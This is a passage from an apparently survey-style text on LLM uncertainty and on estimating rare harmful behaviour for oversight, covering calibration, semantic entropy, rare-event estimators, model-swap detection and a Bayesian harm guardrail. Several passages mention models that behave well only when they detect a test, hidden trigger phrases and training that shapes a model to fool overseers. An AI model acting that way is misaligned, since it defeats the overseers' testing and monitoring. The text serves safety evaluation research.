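| Ask once | 61.2 (24.6) | 80.5 (12.5) | 78.0 (10.7) |
| Repeated answers | 46.0 (17.6) | 62.6 (16.2) | 50.0 (12.7) |
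| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 61.2 (12.8) | 80.7 (12.6) | 78.0 (19.7) |
| Fine-tuned, with five independent answers | 62.2 (15.7) | 80.5 (8.5) | 77.0 (6.7) |

Fine-tuning improved calibration on all three benchmarks, but making the predictions more stable didn't always help. On CSQA, the five independent answers reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 12.7 to 19.7 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration. Unlike another trial in the treatment example, which would be new evidence about the treatment's success rate, another answer from the same model is not new evidence about the right answer. The simulation therefore shows where the model's answers settle, and they may settle on a wrong answer.

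### Agreement, semantic entropy and stated confidence

Most practical methods use much simpler measures. The simplest is *agreement*, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. *Semantic entropy* uses the whole distribution of answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute it. We sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and take the entropy of the distribution over groups. The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats if ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, and zero if all ten mean the same thing.

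Ten samples are typical, which is often too few. If 20 meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed log 10, or 2.3. More generally, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the classical result that, with r possible outcomes and large n, the entropy estimate from n samples is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats.

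McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If three of ten answers have a meaning that appeared only once, about 30% of the probability probably belongs to meanings that haven't appeared. They tested the correction on five open-weight models, treating the entropy computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities as the true value. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples.

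A more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily much better at detecting wrong answers. In the comparison by McCabe and colleagues, estimating the number of possible meanings worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The entropy also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. There are 25 prime numbers below 100, so a model that is asked for one and picks evenly among them has an entropy of log 25, or 3.2 nats, without being uncertain about any of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers raise uncertainty scores. Ambiguous questions lower them, because models often pick one interpretation and answer it confidently.

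Other measures need only one answer. If we have access to token probabilities, we can use the probability of the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "True", known as P(True). If we only have text, we can ask the model to state its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stated confidence adds little computation, while drawing k samples takes k times as much computation as drawing one.

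*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three of these measures using GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The differences are well within the margin of error, and stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50 questions. So there is no clear sign that access to probabilities gives a better measure, though it does avoid the need for many samples.

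The main part of Ding's study used 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 participants who asked each question 50 times. The table shows how well high agreement (at least 80%) predicted a correct answer on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Majority answer correct | Questions with high agreement | Majority correct, given high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
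| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but high agreement raised the chance of a correct answer only from 48% to 52%. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions. In a smaller check on three Claude models, the strongest was also the most overconfident.

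### Calibration after post-training

The pattern in GPT-4.1 is what we would expect from post-training, which can push the probability of a model's preferred answer towards 1 without making that answer right more often. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models are generally well calibrated when predicting the next token, but post-training makes their calibration much worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user suggests it. The paper attributes overconfidence partly to benchmarks, most of which give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

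Different rewards can prevent much of this. Suppose a model states a confidence c along with its answer, and training subtracts (c − 1)² from the reward if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. This penalty is the *Brier score*. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it claims 100% confidence, and 0.24, the lowest possible value, if it claims 60%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with several rewards. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score gave good calibration.

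This training can fail at the start if a model almost always gives the same confidence, such as 95%, because it rarely outputs the lower values that would receive more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first fine-tunes the model on confidence levels derived from its own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. The method is a form of amortised inference that does the repeated sampling during training.

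### Errors that every sample repeats

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99. About 990 of 1,000 samples will repeat the mistake, and drawing a million samples would only give a more precise estimate of that probability. Agreement is high and semantic entropy is close to zero, just as they would be for an equally probable correct answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that models repeated in all of 15 extra samples. As models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, for several methods of detecting both kinds of error in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions.

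| Method | Requires | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe on two models | The same, from both models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the repeated errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them for having no variation. The other methods also did worse on these errors, even though they don't depend on variation. Token probabilities helped somewhat, but a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from a network's internal activations, helped much more.

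Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could miss an error that most people share. If nearly everyone who answers a question repeats the same misconception, a model trained on pairs of answers can predict the second answer without seeing the first. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty is then zero. That estimate correctly reflects how well the model can predict what people say, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

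A second model can help only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues added one to their probe because, when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

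These results measure different things, since the 9.6% includes questions the larger Llama model answered correctly, while the 87% counts only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, and often one is especially tempting. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

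## Estimating rare harmful behaviour

Suppose an overseer can only draw samples, and a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 test runs. If the model's true rate of harmful answers were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That value of p is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. Bayes' rule gives almost the same bound if every rate was equally plausible before the test. In general, the bound after n runs with no harmful answers is about 3/n.

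For a service that answers a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. The bound assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the overseer recognises every failure. If the overseer misses half the failures, the bound doubles. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass any number of runs.

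### Checking which model is running

Test results apply only to the model the overseer tested. A provider could later replace it, for example with a compressed copy that takes less computation to run. An overseer with a trusted copy of the original can check for this with a *two-sample test*. The overseer sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ, for example with MMD. The overseer then repeatedly shuffles the labels that show which model gave each answer, and measures the difference after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the overseer concludes that the models differ, which will be wrong 5% of the time when the models are identical.

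Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time, and the service answers "yes" 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the overseer needs about 1,600 answers from each. If the overseer can read the trusted copy's token probabilities, the 50% is already known, and about 800 answers from the service are enough. If the service also returns token probabilities, a single request reveals the difference, and a long answer allows a comparison at every token.

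However, the same model can return slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and a dishonest provider could run a different model while reporting the original's probabilities. Outside overseers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare new answers with ones they saved earlier.

Samples also can't rule out a rare difference, such as a replacement that behaves differently on one request in a million.

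### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the general problem a name and a definition. Let D be a distribution over inputs x, let M be the model, and let C(y) be 1 if the output y has some property, such as being catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. *Low-probability estimation* is the task of efficiently estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

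when this probability is too small for random sampling. One motivation is the model that behaves well only during tests. An overseer could make D broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, and then even a tiny probability of catastrophe would be a warning.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short strings of independently drawn tokens. There were eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal characters and Spanish words. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model, then kept targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

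*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common, and corrects the result with importance weights. Suppose the model produces the target only when the last two input tokens are both exclamation marks, and each is an exclamation mark with probability 1/1,000. The target then has probability 10⁻⁶. If we instead draw an exclamation mark half the time in each position, a quarter of the inputs produce the target. Each of these has weight (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all inputs is the correct 10⁻⁶.

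Wu and Hilton find such a distribution by using gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's *logit*, the number that the network converts into the target's probability. One version adjusts each position separately, so it can miss the effect of combinations of tokens, as when the target appears only if the last two tokens match. Another runs the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm on whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. The first version worked better on the smaller models, and the second on the larger ones.

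Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given 256-bit hash is infeasible, but we can still estimate that hash's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the hash function as random.

Their *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) doesn't need to find a triggering input. It uses the network's last internal vector, from which the network computes all the logits:

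1. Run n random inputs and record this vector for each.
2. Split each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors.
4. Count the share of artificial vectors that would produce the target.

Suppose the target requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large in one input out of 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about 10 have a large first part and about 10 have a large remainder, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 100 million combinations. Both parts are large in about 100 of them, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶. With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Sorting the parts avoids checking each combination separately.

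The estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If the two parts are rarely large together in real inputs, the true probability might be 10⁻⁸, and QLD's estimate would be 100 times too high.

Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD on average. QLD beat a simple Gaussian fit, which was barely better than guessing the same constant for every target. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures the search found, which developers already do. A method like QLD might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

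### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu (July 2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a method called *multilevel splitting* to the same benchmark. It multiplies conditional probabilities, as in the bit-by-bit approach to scoring described earlier. For each internal vector, the margin is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model chooses the target when the margin is above zero. The method works as follows:

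1. Fit a distribution with heavy tails to the internal vectors from real inputs, and draw many vectors from it.
2. Set a threshold that only some of the vectors' margins exceed. Note their share, discard the rest, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move the vectors around with MCMC, rejecting any move that takes a margin below the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

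If 10% of the vectors survive each round, six rounds are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶, even though each round only involves estimating one of 10%.

Whether this method beat QLD depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. On the squared error of the logarithm, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike, multilevel splitting did better at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton had used a different loss,

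p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. Under this loss, a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. QLD then came out ahead, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

An overseer deciding whether to release a dangerous system may well prefer to overestimate, but multiplying any estimate by a safety factor adds the same kind of caution, so the reversal doesn't make QLD more informative. A better argument for QLD is that its errors varied less from one target to another. The standard deviation of errors across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the method and condition, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. A safety factor large enough to cover the upper end of that range would make most estimates useless.

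The loss that Wu and Hilton used is also infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest targets. They avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a real overseer doesn't know the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates.

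Their own method has a different weakness. Its vectors come from a fitted distribution and might not correspond to any possible text. A poor fit in the tails caused some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs. The true probabilities are uncertain too, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. This gives a relative error of 48%, which is small compared with the methods' errors.

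### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The experiments so far use random inputs and a model that always chooses its most probable token. Deployed models usually sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When they always chose the most probable token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

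A second model judged which answers were harmful. If this judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model being tested never gave a harmful answer. A very low estimated probability of harm can therefore mostly reflect the judge's false alarms.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and correct for the alteration with importance weights. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the network's weights to alter the model and to score each answer under both versions.

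They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can have a large effect. One request had an estimated chance of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a paraphrase had a 19% chance. The lower figure is hard to verify because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request. As with Boltzmann generators, the correction can't make up for failures that the altered copy almost never produces, so the estimate could be far too low.

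*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) develops a method that works without token probabilities. The paper uses it to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method starts with a story, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new story using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with a bias towards difficult text.

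The rule normally requires the probability of each story. But the model itself proposes the new ending, so its probabilities cancel for stories of equal length, and only the change in reading difficulty matters. Dorman and colleagues ran the chain with several strengths of bias and combined the results to recover the original distribution. With about 400 million tokens each, the method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling did. In the far tails, doubling the chain length sometimes changed an estimate by about as much as the estimate itself, so those values give only the order of magnitude.

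Outside researchers could use this method on a closed model if the service will continue a partly written answer. But the method needs a property that varies by degrees. If answers can only be harmful or harmless, and every answer so far is harmless, nothing guides the chain towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded substitute that correlates with the property of interest. The substitute can mislead, however. Stories with the worst readability ratings were often highly repetitive rather than sophisticated, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

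### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer can estimate the probability of harm for each of several thousand test requests, but a deployed model may receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the worst test requests using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing harm, the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵, and the worst of 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the trend continues, the worst of a million will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%.

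According to Anthropic's account of this work, the researchers sometimes estimated each request's probability of getting a harmful answer by sampling many answers. In other cases, according to Angell and colleagues, they used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a substitute. This takes less computation but leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

Extrapolation works only if real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and the test set is large enough to show how the tail behaves. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often be representative of future ones, and propose updating the forecasts during deployment. A hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave would invalidate the forecast, because requests without the phrase would show no trend towards misbehaviour.

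Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast on 7,725 paraphrases of their harmful requests. They used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. But this was an easy test. The two groups were a random split of the same set, and the second was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas forecasting a deployment from a few thousand tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

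### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, hopes to calculate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) starts with the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it once takes about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

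ARC's central conjecture is the *Matching Sampling Principle*. It says that for every type of network there is an estimator of the network's average output that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator takes the network's weights, an explanation of their structure that is about as long as the weights, and a tolerance ε. It must meet three requirements:

- It takes no more computation, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
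- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what those random inputs would achieve.
- It is *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The full statement divides the input into a context and a random part, and requires accuracy only on average over contexts. Otherwise, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

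ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and returns 1 on all 100 that are tested, and the only explanation available predicts an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects the tested inputs to the others. If the network always returns 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this must exist.

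The principle requires only the accuracy of sampling, which can't distinguish a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero, so it doesn't conflict with the hard counting problems described earlier. For the same reason, the principle alone guarantees little about rare harm. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 10,000 runs, it allows a typical error of 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of zero would be accurate enough. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to greatly outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The safety case depends on this further conjecture.

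The strongest result so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) estimates the average output of such a network for Gaussian inputs by calculating how each layer changes the distribution. For example, if z is a standard normal variable, max(z, 0) has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The next layer adds up many such values with known weights, so the sums are close to Gaussian and the calculation can be repeated. The method also tracks correlations and departures from the Gaussian shape, using quantities called *cumulants*.

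For random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions, they prove that the method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, where n is the width of the layers. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments with width 256 and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and running times were less favourable to the method because minor steps in the current code take up most of the time.

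The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made the last step a yes/no test of whether a value exceeded 3, and used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about two in a million, the relative error was below 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about six million samples to be that accurate. The method outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to about 10⁻⁸.

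### What ARC has not solved

These networks had random weights, but a useful estimator has to handle trained ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch a model during training, record new structure as it forms, and give this record to the estimator as the explanation. Developers would then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview from 2026, says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

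Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. The overview proposes learning the input distribution from examples, then mechanistically analysing how the model responds to it. It argues that learning the distribution is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool overseers, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem. Rare harm makes it harder. If one request in a billion is dangerous, ten million recorded requests will probably include none, so the estimate would depend on how the learned distribution extrapolates.

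Weights can also hide what a network does. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way to rewrite programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs the rewritten code came from. ARC expects that if someone obfuscated a model's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. This is another reason to watch the training process, but it means that the method may not help an overseer who receives only a finished model.

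### From test models to deployed ones

The table compares the models and behaviours in these experiments. The last column gives roughly the lowest probability at which ordinary sampling could check the estimates.

| Work | Models | Rare behaviour | Checked down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Trained transformers with 1 to 4 layers | Choosing one particular token | 10⁻⁹ |
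| Wu, Lecomte and colleagues | Random networks, width 256 | One output above a threshold | 10⁻⁸ |
| Dorman and colleagues | Story model with 8 million parameters | Text that is hard to read | 10⁻⁶ |
| Angell and colleagues | Open-weight chat models, mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters | Harmful answers | 10⁻⁴ |

Probabilities near one in a billion matter for a service with billions of requests, but all the estimates at that level concern tiny models and a single token or number. The only experiments on realistic harm can be checked only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues worked with production models, Claude 3 and 3.5, but they forecast risk across many requests and did not develop a new way to measure a very small probability for one request.

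Deployed models also write long reasoning traces, use tools and act over many steps. Angell and colleagues showed how to extend their importance weights to reasoning traces and conversations, but tested only single answers without reasoning. Each token multiplies the weight by another factor, so over thousands of tokens a few samples could easily carry nearly all the total weight.

Computing power may be less of a barrier for developers. Dorman and colleagues needed about a billion tokens for their estimates, and they note that Google processes around 10¹⁵ tokens a month, or a billion every three seconds. But their estimates covered only one prompt, with stories of 100 tokens. With answers of 10,000 tokens, the same number of steps would take 100 times as many tokens per prompt, and the chain might also need more steps to explore such long texts.

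## Oversight by a model that predicts harm

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a system fails across many requests. An overseer could instead check each action just before the system takes it. A second model would predict the action's consequences, and a *guardrail* would block the action if the predicted harm passed a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) favour checking at run time because nobody can test a system on every possible input, while judging one specific answer is more likely to be feasible.

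The guardrail needs the probability of harm given the action and the evidence. Suppose an AI agent asks to run a clean-up script on a hospital's server, and the harm is permanent loss of patient records. A language model can write a convincing story in which the script destroys the records, but it could write the same story about a script that is a thousand times less likely to destroy them.

Suppose the probability of losing the records is 1 in 10,000 if the agent does nothing and 3 in 10,000 if it runs the script. If we simulated 10,000 futures with the script and 10,000 without it, we would expect three losses with the script and one without. But in about 37% of such experiments, the futures without the script contain no losses, so we can't estimate the ratio of the two probabilities. In about 22%, the script looks no riskier than doing nothing. To measure the logarithm of the ratio with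 a standard error of 0.1, we would need about 1.3 million futures of each kind for this single decision.

### Why a prompt is not an observed fact

The simplest predictor of harm is an existing language model with a suitable prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explores this approach, treating a pretrained model as a predictor of the world and prompts as evidence. A prompt might be the opening of a document from the situation of interest. One danger the paper discusses is that the model may infer that another AI wrote the document, and then predict what a harmful AI would write.

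A prompt conditions the model on somebody having written a text, but the overseer wants to condition on the fact it reports. Suppose the prompt says that an engineer checked the script and found no faults. Suppose also that 98% of the documents containing this sentence are maintenance logs, where data loss follows 0.1% of the time, and the other 2% are thrillers and accident reports, where it follows 90% of the time. A perfect predictor of text would then give a loss probability of 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.9%, which is 19 times the rate in the logs. Adding a date and a server name to the prompt would make a thriller less likely, but the evidence would still be that somebody wrote the sentence.

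Observing an action also differs from choosing it. If technicians run the script mostly on servers that are already failing, data loss will often follow even if the script is harmless. The guardrail needs the probability of harm when the agent's decision to run the script doesn't depend on the server's condition. The usual notation for this is P(harm | do(script)), where *do* marks an action that someone imposes.

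### Scientist AI

*Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories, combined with an inference machine that answers questions, and suggests using it as a guardrail for AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design.

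The 2026 design works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A step called *contextualization* converts all training data into such statements, so "Hello!" might become "Yoshua uttered Hello!". It also separates facts from claims. Measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is therefore evidence that someone made the claim, and the claim's truth remains a separate unknown. If this works, an overseer can condition on the statement "the script has no faults" being true, which a prompt can't do.

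The *Predictor* is a neural network Q that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior given a broad prior over causal models of the world and a fixed set of contextualized data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this target with that of language models, which initially learn to predict the next words of a text. The Predictor returns the probability directly, so estimating a probability of 3 in 10,000 takes no more samples than estimating one of 50%.

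For harder questions, a second network called the *Explainer* proposes other statements that bear on the answer. In the hospital example, it might propose z, "the script deletes the backups". Suppose the Predictor gives z a probability of 0.001 if the agent runs the script, and gives a loss of records a probability of 0.2 if z is true and 0.0001 if it is false. Then

P(loss | do(script)) = 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003.

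A perfectly coherent Predictor would return 0.0003 no matter which statements the Explainer proposed. Averaging helps because a network's direct answer may be worse than its answers to the smaller questions. The proposed statements also give the overseer a reason for the number.

However, the averaging can bring back the difficulty of counting rare events. In the 2026 definition, the Explainer proposes statements and the system samples their truth values from the Predictor. If we draw 100 truth values for z, all of them are false about 90% of the time, and the average is then 0.0001, the same as for doing nothing. With one statement we can add up both cases, as above, but 30 statements have about a billion combinations of truth values. The system could sample the dangerous cases more often if it used importance weights, but the design doesn't include a method for this.

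### The guardrail's rule

The guardrail compares the *log-odds* of harm with and without the action. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), also written logit p. If H is the harm and c is the context, the rise in log-odds is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(act)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain)),

and the guardrail counts a negative value as zero. It blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold α. For the script, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1 nats, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Comparing with abstention means that the script isn't blamed for losses that would have happened anyway.

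Rises from 25% to 50% and from one in a billion to three in a billion are also both 1.1 nats. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would probably want to limit the absolute increase in probability as well. When Bengio and colleagues set a limit for a whole deployment, they partly deal with this by replacing every probability below some small value with that value, so that changes between extremely small risks don't count.

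The formal definition in the 2026 paper covers one kind of action, releasing the Predictor's answer to a question. Releasing an answer can cause harm, and it can also change the outcome being predicted. Suppose that publishing a probability q of a bank run makes the run happen with probability 0.1 + 0.5q. Only q = 0.2 remains correct after publication, and the system should look for such a value before it applies the guardrail. If the guardrail checks an agent's actions instead, someone has to choose a safe default to compare them with. Doing nothing is a poor default if, for example, the agent is halfway through restarting a hospital's servers.

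### A bound from the worst plausible theory

The script might be safe under one theory of how the server works and dangerous under another. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows how to bound the harm without knowing which theory is true. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
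| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The posterior average is 0.77%, which is far too low if C is true. The proposed bound is the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. A theory qualifies if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Here α is now a plausibility cutoff, not the guardrail's threshold. With α = 0.05, A and B qualify and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.005, C also qualifies and the bound is 50%.

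If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which never rises on average because the true theory generates the data. The probability that the posterior ever falls to δ times the prior is therefore at most δ. The data don't need to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own actions affect what it observes.

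The guarantee becomes weak when there are many theories. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, 95% confidence would require an α below 5 × 10⁻⁸. With α that small, some theory that still counts as plausible will probably predict disaster from almost any action. We also don't know the true theory's prior probability, because we don't know which theory is true. If that probability is zero, there is no guarantee.

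A second result applies to independent data. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the probability given by the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. In the table that theory is C, so the bound is 50%. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on an agent choosing among ten actions with uncertain rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, so they could compute the posterior exactly. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was small, and when α was large it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values did about as well as using the posterior average, which prevented all explosions at strict thresholds but allowed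 many at looser ones.

The 2026 guardrail also uses the posterior average. This avoids the search for a worst theory, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem, but loses the guarantee. If C were true, the guardrail would act on a harm probability of 0.77% when the actual probability is 50%.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. It calls a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over a whole deployment, as judged by the exact posterior. It then groups Predictors with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. The theorem states that

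P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

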